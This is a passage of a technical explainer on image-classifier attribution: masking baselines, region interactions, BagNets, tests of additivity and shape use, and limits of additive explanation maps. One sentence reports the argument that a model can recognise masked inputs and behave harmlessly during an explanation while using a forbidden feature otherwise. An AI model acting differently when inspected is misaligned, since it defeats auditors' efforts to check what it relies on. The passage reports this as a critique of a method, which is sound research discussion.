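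A single value of b in MCal doesn't change pair interactions, because it appears in all four scores and cancels out. Using a separate b for each masking rate can reduce false interactions. In the earlier example, the mask lowered the bird's score by 3, 4 and 4 when one, two and three regions were hidden, so adding those amounts back would remove the false interactions completely. But MCal is trained without information about how much of a drop the mask caused, so b may also make up for evidence that is really gone.

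Separate versions of W can create new interactions. For the same bird, the beak, eye and wing contribute exactly 4, 4 and 6, and the mask adds no bias. If the correction doubled the score of every masked image, the interaction between beak and eye with the wing visible would be 14 − 20 − 20 + 12 = −14, even though the regions contribute independently.

### Two meanings of "absent"

MCal's answer of 0.8 could be right or wrong, depending on whether "absent" means replaced by a fixed baseline, such as a grey patch, or averaged over plausible content. Researchers have debated this choice mostly for tabular data, but it also arises for images.

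Take a classifier that gives a photograph 10 points if it contains a beak and ignores eyes completely. Suppose that half of all photographs show both a beak and an eye, and the other half show neither. Suppose also that the classifier handles grey patches well. For a photograph with both, the scores are:

| Visible regions | Grey patches | Average over plausible content |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 |
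| beak | 10 | 10 |
| eye | 0 | 10 |
| beak and eye | 10 | 10 |

With grey patches, the beak's Shapley value is 10 and the eye's is 0. With plausible content, each gets 2.5, because the filled-in image always has a beak when the eye is visible. The eye therefore gets credit although the classifier never uses it. The pair interaction also changes from 0 to 10 − 10 − 10 + 5 = −5, so the regions look redundant, but this redundancy comes from the photographs rather than the classifier.

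Blücher and colleagues avoid this false interaction by filling each region of a pair without using the other. Hiding the beak then gives 5 even when the eye is visible, and the interaction is 10 − 5 − 10 + 5 = 0. But some fills no longer fit the image and can produce, for example, a head with an eye but no beak.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit when they averaged over plausible values, because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. It received none when they drew replacements independently of the other inputs, which breaks such correlations much as a grey patch does.

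Chen and colleagues argue that each method suits a different purpose, and give an example of each. People refused a loan need to know what the bank's model responds to. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by both methods and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the method that ignores correlations. This was almost certain to happen, because for a linear model that method's scores measure exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average.

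The other example uses a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model was trained on this data, and the genes were then ranked. This time, the ranking that respected correlations found more of the 40. A sparse model often picks only one gene from a correlated group, so sharing credit across the group recovers causal genes that the model left out. This helps a biologist studying the disease but would mislead someone trying to debug the model.

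The main argument against grey patches and other unnatural inputs is that a model's behaviour on them may be unrelated to its behaviour in use. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that a model shouldn't be penalised for failing on inputs far from its training data, though regulators may still want to know how it handles them. Blücher and colleagues add that such inputs make deception easy, because a model can detect them and behave harmlessly during the explanation while using a forbidden feature the rest of the time.

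In the beak example, grey patches gave the right answer only because the classifier handled them well. If each patch itself also lowered the score by 3 points, covering the eye would lower it from 10 to 7, and the eye would again wrongly get credit. Plausible content avoids that error but is much harder to produce. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage even for tables, which have far fewer values to model than a photograph. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that tests the effect of changing an input but uses only realistic combinations. It can't separate the effects of the beak and the eye here, because no realistic photograph has one without the other.

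Retraining also commits the user to one side of this dispute. According to Covert and colleagues, a network trained on masked images with the usual loss learns the probability of each class given the visible regions. In the example, it could learn to recognise a bird by its eye whenever the beak is masked. A map that credits the eye would then be correct for the retrained network but wrong for the original, which ignored eyes.

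## BagNets and the test of whether separate regions add up

Even a classifier that handles masked images perfectly may combine regions in ways that an additive map can't capture. Most of these combinations are impossible in a classifier whose internal features each depend only on a small patch of the image and whose class score is a plain average of patch scores. In such a classifier, regions further apart than the patch width contribute independently.

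To see why, take windows q pixels on a side at N positions across the image, and let e(p) be the evidence for "bird" from the window at position p. The logit is

v = (1/N) × the sum of e(p) over all N positions

If at least q pixels separate a beak from a tail, horizontally or vertically, no window touches both. Hiding the tail then leaves the evidence from every window that touches the beak unchanged, so the pair interaction is exactly zero. This holds regardless of which other regions are visible and what fixed content replaces the hidden ones. More generally, a dividend m(S) can be nonzero only if one window touches every region in S.

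With 33-pixel windows and the usual grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, a patch can interact only with patches up to two steps away, so about 90% of the 19,110 possible pairs can't interact. The other 1,950 pairs can, and the beak and eye of a small bird will often share a window. A black square can still look like evidence for "crossword puzzle", although the errors from distant squares add without interacting.

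### How BagNets work

Before deep learning, the most successful image classifiers counted "visual words", which are clusters of similar small image features, much as a program might sort documents by counting their words. They ignored where in the image each visual word occurred. These bag-of-features models reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75% on ImageNet, where a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.

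Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a neural network on the same principle. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which keeps the windows small. It works like this:

1. The network turns each window of q × q pixels into a list of 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier converts each list into evidence for each of the 1,000 classes, which gives one heatmap per class.
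3. The network averages each heatmap to get the logit for that class, then converts the logits into probabilities.

BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel windows, about the same as AlexNet (2012), and 87.6% with 33-pixel windows. A 33-pixel window covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so small details are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. BagNets are somewhat less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 and slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570.

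Small patches are also enough to classify many simpler images correctly. Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, trained a ResNet-18 only on patches of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, labelling each patch with its photograph's class. Averaging the patch logits gave 66.7% accuracy with 4 × 4 patches and 84.2% with 8 × 8.

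Because a BagNet's logit is an average of window scores, its mistakes are easy to trace. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. A photograph of a cleaver was classified as "Granny Smith" because the edges of a sliced cucumber looked like those of an apple. Brendel and Bethge also point out that, with this design, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

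Each number on a BagNet heatmap comes from one window, and the windows overlap. If they are 8 pixels apart, as in a later BagNet for retinal images, a 16-pixel patch can affect 36 of them. The numbers add up exactly to the logit, but hiding a patch doesn't simply remove the number displayed over it.

### Where the argument fails for ordinary networks

In most convolutional networks, the receptive field of the final features is far too wide for this argument. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in pixels:

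1 + the sum, over the layers, of (filter width − 1) × the product of the strides of all earlier layers

Three layers of 3-pixel filters with a stride of 1 have a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first two layers have a stride of 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. A 1 × 1 filter doesn't widen the receptive field, which is why BagNets use so many of them.

This formula gives a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) gives about 425 for ResNet-50. Both ResNet-50 figures exceed the usual input width of 224 pixels, so each "local" feature may describe the whole photograph. Like a BagNet, ResNet-50 ends by averaging its features and applying a linear classifier, but those features may already combine information from distant regions.

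A wide receptive field allows regions to interact, but doesn't mean that they interact strongly. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that influence on a feature follows a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full field. A network may therefore behave more locally than its receptive field suggests.

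Non-linear final layers can create interactions even when the features are local. VGG-16 passes its last feature maps through fully connected layers that set negative values to zero. If the beak and the tail each add 1 to a unit that computes max(0, sum − 1), the output is 0 when only one is visible and 1 when both are. The interaction is 1, no matter how far apart the beak and the tail are.

In a transformer, attention mixes regions in every layer. Even its averaging step creates interactions, because the weights of the remaining tokens always sum to 1. For example, suppose the tokens for beak, eye and sky have equal weights and the values 6, 2 and 1. Their average is 3 with all three tokens, 3.5 without the eye, 1.5 without the beak and 1 with only the sky, so the interaction between beak and eye is 3 − 3.5 − 1.5 + 1 = −1. A BagNet avoids this because it always divides by the same number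 of windows.

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) adds attention to a BagNet. The model extracts features from 33-pixel windows of retinal photographs and mixes them with attention before computing an evidence map and averaging it. Attention raised a BagNet's accuracy at grading macular degeneration from 74.5% to 76.8%. The map still sums to the logit (after dividing by the number of cells), but a lesion elsewhere can now change the evidence in a cell, so the logit is no longer an exact sum over regions of the photograph.

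The final conversion from logits to probabilities creates interactions between regions even in a BagNet. For example, two distant regions might each add 4 to a "bird" logit that starts at 0, while the logit of the only other class stays at 0. The probability of "bird" is then 0.5 with neither region, 0.982 with one and 0.9997 with both. The interaction in probability is −0.46, so the regions look redundant even though their effects on the logit are additive.

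### What sparse features add

A network's features are sparse if only a few of them are active for any one image. Sparsity makes a sum over features easier to read, since most of its terms are zero. In a BagNet, it also limits which regions can matter.

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, combined the two ideas to detect early diabetic eye disease. Their BagNet uses 33-pixel windows, and its training minimises

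the classification error + λ × the sum of the absolute values in the evidence maps

where a larger λ pushes more of the map to zero. The network was 90.6% accurate, comparable to an ordinary ResNet-50. Of the high-evidence regions it highlighted, 96% contained lesions that ophthalmologists had marked. Locality suits this task because early signs such as tiny haemorrhages are small and recognisable on their own. Too much sparsity can be harmful, however. With their attention hybrid, Djoumessi and colleagues found that stronger penalties often made the network miss late stages of the disease, probably because the training data contained few examples.

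Sparsity without locality doesn't make regions independent. For example, a network's "bird" score might depend on a single feature that activates only when the beak, wing and tail are all visible. The entire score is then a three-way dividend, and every smaller dividend is zero.

In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) compared late units of AlexNet and VGG-16 with neurons in monkey visual cortex and found similar sparseness. But when black squares covered half of a simple outline shape, units in VGG-16's second-to-last layer responded only minimally, whatever the shape. If the parts of the outline had contributed separately, about half the response should have remained on average. The squares themselves may have caused some of the loss, so this is only suggestive evidence of interactions.

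Brendel and Bethge considered adding sparsity to BagNets by assigning windows to explicit visual words, but saw no benefit for interpretability. Distant regions in their network are independent entirely because the windows are small and the averaging is linear.

### Testing additivity in ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge also tested how far ordinary networks share this independence. For several patch sizes they did the following:

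1. Divide the image into a grid of square patches.
2. Choose every second patch in every second row. This selects about a quarter of the image and leaves a gap one patch wide between the chosen patches.
3. Replace one chosen patch with its own average colour and record the drop in the logit. Restore it, repeat this for each of the others and add up the drops.
4. Replace all the chosen patches at once and record the joint drop.
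5. Calculate the correlation between the summed drops and the joint drops.

The two totals must be equal for a BagNet whose windows are no wider than the patches, but they can differ in an ordinary network, as they did for the bird's beak and eye (22 versus 12).

VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, showed more. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a strategy at least partly like a BagNet's, and that VGG-16 comes closest.

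A high correlation between the summed drops and the joint drops does not show that they are equal, because correlation ignores scale and constant offsets. If the summed drops for three photographs were 4, 8 and 12 and the joint drops were 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be 1 even though each sum was twice the joint drop. Reporting the typical difference between the two totals in logit units would be more informative.

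Regions can interact even when the totals are equal, because an interaction of +4 between one pair of patches would cancel an interaction of −4 between another. To detect this, researchers could mask random subsets of the chosen patches, not just one patch at a time or all of them at once.

The design also changes the number of patches and their spacing along with their size. In a 224-pixel image, 28-pixel patches give 16 chosen patches, 56-pixel patches give four, and 112-pixel patches give one. With one patch, the summed and joint drops are identical for any network. Larger patches therefore push the correlation towards 1 partly because there are fewer effects to combine, not only because the patches are further apart.

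The baseline is another weakness. Flat squares in a regular grid may disturb a convolutional network, as blacked-out patches did in experiments by Jain and colleagues. This could create false interactions or hide real ones.

In a second comparison, which doesn't involve adding effects together, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and measured the remaining probability of the top class. With heatmaps from a BagNet with 17-pixel windows, this probability fell to 0.151 for VGG-16 and 0.263 for ResNet-50. With the best of four attribution methods that had full access to the tested network, it fell to 0.162 and 0.379. BagNets and ordinary networks therefore seem to use many of the same image parts, but this doesn't show that they combine those parts in the same way.

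The ordinary networks in these tests date from 2014 to 2017. The results show that a network can be accurate with only weak long-range interactions, but a 30-pixel limit for VGG-16 is not evidence about a transformer from 2026.

### Scrambled textures

A BagNet's logits don't depend on where its windows are in the image. To test VGG-16 for the same property, Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis algorithm. It generates an image in which the network's features occur together about as often as in the original photograph, but in different places. A photograph of a dog might become a patchwork of fur, eyes and bits of ear.

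VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, while people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. VGG-16 therefore relied mostly on local features rather than overall shape. The test suits VGG-16 unusually well, because the algorithm preserves statistics of features from this kind of network. It doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, for reasons that were unclear in 2019.

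Ignoring how regions are arranged is also different from adding up their scores. A classifier that requires both a wheel and a saddle, in any position, ignores arrangement, but the two parts interact strongly. Another classifier might give one point for blue at the top of the image and one for green at the bottom. Its score is additive, even though scrambling the image ruins its performance. Tests of arrangement can show that a network isn't a bag of features, but they don't measure interactions directly.

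### Do current models use the arrangement of parts?

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, an image generator refines one set of pieces until each arrangement looks like its intended object. A network scores a point only if it classifies both images correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories would get about 1% of pairs right.

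A classifier that judged each piece separately and ignored its position would give both images the same score, so it would always get at least one wrong. These are some of the results for the 86 pretrained networks:

| Network | Pairs with both images correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel windows | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 23.6% |
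| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | 77.8% |

The best networks approached human performance. ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since it was nearly the same for the labelled-image ViT (76.4%) and SigLIP (75.0%).

Rearranging the pieces also creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network could use these instead of the overall shape. The BagNets' low scores are evidence against this, because their windows can cover parts of two adjoining pieces, but a network with somewhat larger windows might still use them. The images are painted in black on grey, so a network may also fail on a pair because it handles paintings badly rather than because it ignores arrangement.

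Doshi and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in DINOv2. They restricted attention in one layer at a time so that each patch could draw information only from patches within one or two steps. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the score, while allowing only more distant connections had little effect. This is more direct evidence of interaction than the score itself, because it shows that the network needs to combine information from distant patches. The ViT trained on labels, which had a much lower score, depended less on these connections.

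*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that networks which pass on only their strongest activations rely more on shape when shape and texture conflict. Doshi and colleagues found the same rise in shape bias but no improvement on the anagrams, which suggests that suppressing texture can make a network favour shape without helping it recognise how parts fit together.

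### Shuffled photographs

Shuffling the pieces of an ordinary photograph instead tests whether a network can classify it without their original arrangement. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 photographs into 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grids and shuffled the pieces. They tested 12 networks and 20 people, showing the people each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy some of them kept.

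| | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so training alone can more than double the accuracy kept with 6 × 6 pieces. Part of the gain may come from training on similar images. Burgert and colleagues note that some training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, such as cutting out rectangles.

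Besides rearranging an image, shuffling cuts through local features and creates false edges, so the basic ResNet-50 could resemble a bag of local features and still drop to 28%. With 6 × 6 pieces, each about 37 pixels wide, only 2% to 3% of all possible 33-pixel windows lie entirely within one piece, so even a BagNet would receive mostly damaged windows. With 3 × 3 pieces, about 43% of the windows stay intact. Burgert and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on "local shape", which fits this explanation better than reliance on the arrangement of whole parts does.

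*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes a cleaner intervention that leaves the picture uncut. Early in the network, it replaces only the features that encode a patch's position. Replacing them with features from the same position in another photograph lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between different positions in one photograph lowered it by 25 to 32 points and led to a coffee pot being classified as a "water jug". These classifiers clearly use position, and false edges cannot explain the loss.

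*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that many recent transformers internally use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds, and that several still do so when textures are random. The result doesn't show how much the final classification depends on this separation.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the image tokens that the language model in LLaVA 1.5 7B receives, and performance on questions about images fell by only 0.2% to 2.74%. This is weak evidence about whether regions of the original image contribute separately, because the tokens had already passed through a vision transformer, which could combine patches and record their positions before the shuffling.

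In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), ResNet-50s learned to identify which image generator had made a picture. When trained and tested on shuffled pictures, they were 99.43% accurate with 32-pixel pieces and 92.49% accurate with 8-pixel pieces. Local detail is therefore enough for this task, but because these networks learned from shuffled pictures, the result doesn't show that a network trained on normal pictures would ignore arrangement.

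Models trained with captions do well on both the anagrams and the shuffled photographs, and these results are compatible. A network may recognise a wolf from its fur when the outline is broken up, and from its outline when the fur doesn't help. The two kinds of evidence are then redundant, like the two wheels of the car, so hiding part of the outline may barely lower the "wolf" score while the fur is visible.

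## Functions that no additive map can describe

Even the linear fit with the smallest squared error left about a quarter of the variance in the bird's eight scores unexplained. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for simple functions in which regions interact, and gives bounds on how small the errors can get when each region can be assigned any number. Another theorem, first posted in 2022, shows that even a perfectly additive model can behave in ways that its attribution map doesn't reveal.

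### Insertion and deletion error

You and colleagues define two errors for each set of regions S:

insertion error = | v(S) − v(none) − the sum of the numbers of the regions in S |

deletion error = | v(all) − v(all regions except S) − the sum of the numbers of the regions in S |

Insertion error concerns what a set of regions S adds to a fully masked image, and deletion error concerns what the full image loses without S. The total error is the sum over all 2^d sets that d regions can form. These errors depend on the values of the scores, whereas the insertion and deletion tests introduced with RISE use only the ranking of pixels.

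For the bird, the three maps from earlier sections do very differently:

| Numbers for beak, eye and wing | Total insertion error | Total deletion error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 (each region shown alone) | 14 | 66 |
| 5, 5, 4 (Shapley values) | 26 | 26 |
| 11, 11, 8 (occlusion scores) | 90 | 38 |

Occlusion scores exactly predict the effect of removing any single region. Their total deletion error is still larger than the Shapley values' because they overestimate the effect whenever two or more regions are removed together.

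No additive map can get the bird's insertion error below 14. In an additive map, the beak adds the same amount whether or not the eye is visible, so the pair interaction of its predictions is always zero. When the wing is masked, the true interaction between the beak and eye is 4, so the map's errors on the four scores used to calculate it must total at least 4. When the wing is visible, the true interaction is 10, so the errors on the other four scores must total at least 10. The two calculations use each of the eight scores once, so the total error is at least 14.

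### A product of d regions

The simplest function in the paper is a product of d binary features. The score is 1 if all d regions are visible and 0 otherwise. Deleting any non-empty set of regions lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true deletion effect of every such set is 1.

With two regions numbered a and b, the total deletion error is

|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|

If the map assigns 1 to each region, it gives the correct drop for each one but predicts a drop of 2 for the pair instead of 1. If it assigns ½ to each, it gives the correct drop for the pair but is off by ½ for each region. The total error is 1 in both cases, and by the interaction argument it can't be lower.

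With three regions, you can give them all the same number t without making the best total worse, because the regions are interchangeable and the error is convex. The total is then

3|1 − t| + 3|1 − 2t| + |1 − 3t|

The minimum is 2, at t = ½. With four regions, the total is 4|1 − t| + 6|1 − 2t| + 4|1 − 3t| + |1 − 4t|, which has a minimum of 5 at any t between ⅓ and ½.

For larger products, You and colleagues prove that a linear program gives a lower bound on the total. They solved it numerically for 2 to 20 regions and found that the totals closely followed an exponential curve. They only conjecture that the growth is exponential in general.

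For this function, the hand calculation settles the conjecture. The total is a weighted sum of the distances from t to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so the best t is their weighted median. Substituting it gives a minimum of

(the number of ways to choose half of the d regions, rounding down) − 1

This is 1, 2, 5, 9 and 19 as the number of regions goes from two to six, and 184,755 for twenty regions. When there are many regions, each added region nearly doubles it, so it grows exponentially.

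However, the number of sets doubles too. Twenty regions have 1,048,576 sets, so the average error per set is only 0.18, less than the 0.25 for two regions. The best map gives each of the twenty regions about 0.1, which is nearly right for most sets because they contain about ten regions. It does much worse on the cases people usually ask about, predicting that hiding one region lowers the score by 0.1 and that hiding everything lowers it by 2, when the true drop is 1 in both cases.

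### Two overlapping products

By contrast, You et al. prove that the total insertion error for a single product never has to exceed 1. Assigning 0 to every region gives an error of exactly 1, however many regions there are, because the map is then wrong only for the full set. But this map assigns no importance to any region, and the one image it gets wrong is the original photograph.

The insertion error also grows when the score includes a second product that shares some regions with the first. You et al. divide the regions into three equal blocks, P, Q and R. The score gets one point if all of P and Q is visible and another if all of Q and R is visible. With one region per block, the smallest possible total insertion error is 2, which results from giving the shared region an attribution of 1 and the others 0.

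They again computed bounds for up to 20 regions and conjectured exponential growth. Their fitted curve is poor for small cases, since it gives 11.6 for three regions, where the true minimum is 2. But the growth itself follows from the same interaction argument:

1. Fix which regions of R are visible, and pick one region x in P.
2. When the rest of P and all of Q are visible, x adds 1 to the score. When they are all hidden, x adds 0.
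3. An additive map gives x the same effect in both cases, so its errors on these four scores total at least 1.
4. There are 2^(d/3) choices for step 1, and each uses four different sets, so the total error is at least 2^(d/3).

A map of zeros has a total error of exactly twice the lower bound, so the minimum total error lies between the two. This minimum grows by a factor of about 1.26 with each added region, while the number of sets of regions doubles. With 18 regions, the map of zeros has a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, which is less than 0.0005 per set, so the total is large only because there are so many sets.

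Weiqiu You and colleagues prove bounds on how well an explanation with one term per region can predict the effect of masking, not on how accurate the network can be. Their conclusion that networks with one term per region can't model even simple polynomials is therefore broader than their theorems support. In their definition, the weight on each region's term can depend on the whole image, so a network could compute the entire polynomial inside one region's weight. It would then predict every image correctly, even though its region scores poorly described the effect of masking.

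The errors come entirely from interactions in the function. Correlated features have also been blamed, but the proofs don't use any data in which features could be correlated.

### When an additive model defeats the map

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a different kind of limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

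- Completeness: the numbers add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline (or its average output over several baselines).
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are linear and complete. Occlusion scores are linear but not complete, since the bird's scores add up to 30 instead of 14.

The theorem shows that for some questions about a model's behaviour, no complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. One such question is whether a small change to the input would raise or lower the score.

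The class of possible models must also be moderately rich. Roughly, it must contain models that behave in different ways near the input and can vary freely further away, so that behaviour in one place doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but a class of only linear models doesn't.

An example with one region illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the score depends on the region's brightness, which is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the black baseline.

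| Brightness | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 (photograph) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Making the region slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's. Yet the region gets an attribution of 2 in both models, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. The same happens in models with many regions, at least for methods that give zero to any feature the model ignores, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that this zero rule and completeness together determine the attributions of any model that depends on a single feature. By linearity, adding the same terms for other regions to A and B then leaves their attribution maps identical.

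Suppose someone has to decide from the map alone whether brightening the region would raise the score. Any rule they use must answer "yes" with the same probability p for A and B, so it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so if both models are possible, no rule can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

Both models are additive, so this failure involves no interactions. They give the same score v(S) to every masked image, so testing more masks or measuring interactions between regions wouldn't distinguish them. In the product example, the additive map lost information that the table of masked scores contained. Here the table lacks the information needed to tell the models apart, because masking only compares the original brightness with black.

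### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity can still fail to answer certain questions, but several papers misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) says they prove that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both. Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. You and colleagues summarise it as showing that linear models can't capture very complex ones, but model B has only one bend, and the failure doesn't depend on approximating it badly.

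The main reply to the theorem is that it covers only particular questions and worst cases. An attribution of 2 correctly measures how much the score changes between a black region and the original one, and for an additive model such numbers also predict the score under every combination of masks. They don't predict the effect of making a region slightly brighter. The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, so it fails if one model violates it. A map could still be a useful guide for most trained networks, though the theorem gives no reason to expect this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau interpret the result similarly, saying that a large positive attribution doesn't show that a feature is important if the assumptions about the model are too general.

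Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first, then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. For models A and B, one extra run with the region slightly brighter is enough to answer the question.

Another way around this limit is to know more about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what an explanation adds once you know the model's prediction. They compare the set of functions that fit the prediction with the subset that also fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

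For tabular data, SHAP is provably uninformative if you know only that the model is some decision tree, but informative if you know that the tree is shallow. A shallow tree also limits interactions. If no path through the tree has more than three splits, every dividend of more than three features is zero.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex black boxes provide no tangible information about the model. Their definition doesn't support such a strong claim, because an explanation it counts as uninformative can still rule out many functions, as long as the set that remains is as complex as before.

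### Scoring groups instead of single regions

An additive map fails on a product because the effect belongs to the whole set of regions. Giving the set its own number removes the error. You count a group's number when predicting an insertion only if all its regions are visible, and when predicting a deletion if at least one of them is deleted. The product of d regions then needs one group, which contains every region and has the number 1. The two overlapping products need two groups.

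You et al. prove that this works for any polynomial, with one group for each distinct set of inputs that it multiplies together. Harsanyi dividends extend the result to any table of scores, so the bird needs five groups, one for each nonzero dividend.

An exact description in terms of groups can require many numbers even when the rule is simple. If any one of ten patches of lawn is enough to raise a score by 5, all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches have a nonzero dividend, which is 5 for sets with an odd number of patches and −5 for sets with an even number.

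Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, avoid this growth by dividing the features into non-overlapping groups that don't interact with one another. Their example is the function X₁ + 2 × X₂ × X₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, although setting X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting X₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives X₁ a score of 1 and the pair X₂ and X₃ a joint score of 2.

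To find the groups, the algorithm tests whether a feature interacts with a whole block of others. If it does, the algorithm halves the block and tests each half, repeating this until it finds the individual features that interact with the first. For n features, the number of tests grows as n log n, far more slowly than the number of sets.

Because the groups can't overlap, two products that share a feature merge into one group. The bird's three regions also form a single group, and its score of 14 doesn't show how they work together. In a network where most patches interact at least weakly, the whole image could end up as one group unless the threshold for an interaction is high enough to exclude the weak ones.

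### Sum-of-Parts: learning the groups

You and colleagues build a classifier around groups that may overlap. BagNets also add up scores for groups of pixels, but their groups are fixed windows. Sum-of-Parts chooses new groups for each image:

1. An attention module scores the image's patches several times over. Each set of scores defines a group, which consists of the 20% of patches with the highest scores. There are at most 20 groups.
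2. A pretrained classifier, the backbone, runs once on each group with all other patches blacked out. Its weights stay frozen.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight, and many of the weights are exactly zero.
4. The final logit for each class is the sum of the groups' logits multiplied by their weights.

The two attention modules learn from the correct class labels alone, so nobody has to mark which patches belong together. Choosing the top 20% of patches is all-or-nothing, which blocks the gradients needed for training. To get around this, You et al. multiply each group's logits by the difference between the attention on its chosen patches and the attention on the rest.

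The method was tested on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with marked objects, using a vision transformer as the backbone. To compare it with LIME and SHAP, each image was classified from only the 20% of patches that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Share of images misclassified | What the prediction uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified backbone | 0.097 | the whole image |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | up to 20 groups |
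| SHAP version | 0.306 | one group |
| LIME version | 0.327 | one group |
| BagNet | 0.501 | fixed windows |

Sum-of-Parts did better than the other methods that restrict the prediction to parts of the image, but it made almost three times as many errors as the unmodified backbone. Some of the extra errors may come from blacking out 80% of the image for each group. The Sum-of-Parts paper argues that vision transformers tolerate this well, but the study it cites, by Jain and colleagues, found some missingness bias in transformers too when patches were blacked out.

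The comparison with LIME and SHAP favours Sum-of-Parts because its groups can together cover the whole image, while the LIME and SHAP versions use only a fifth of it. LIME and SHAP also had only 20 runs of the backbone per image, compared with about 1,000 in the experiments described earlier. Errors for Sum-of-Parts stopped falling at about five groups, and using only two raised the error rate by 6 percentage points.

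The shape of a learned group could also reveal the class. The attention module might recognise beagles and always mark them with the same pattern of patches, so that the backbone would hardly need the contents of the patches. To check this, You et al. trained another network to predict the class from the outlines of the groups alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with 13.40% for groups from one of the gradient-based methods.

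The zero-error theorem doesn't apply to the trained model, because the groups and their weights depend on the whole image. The groups' contributions always add up to the output for the original image, but masking one patch can change which groups the model picks. You therefore can't predict the new score by subtracting the contributions of the groups that contained the patch.

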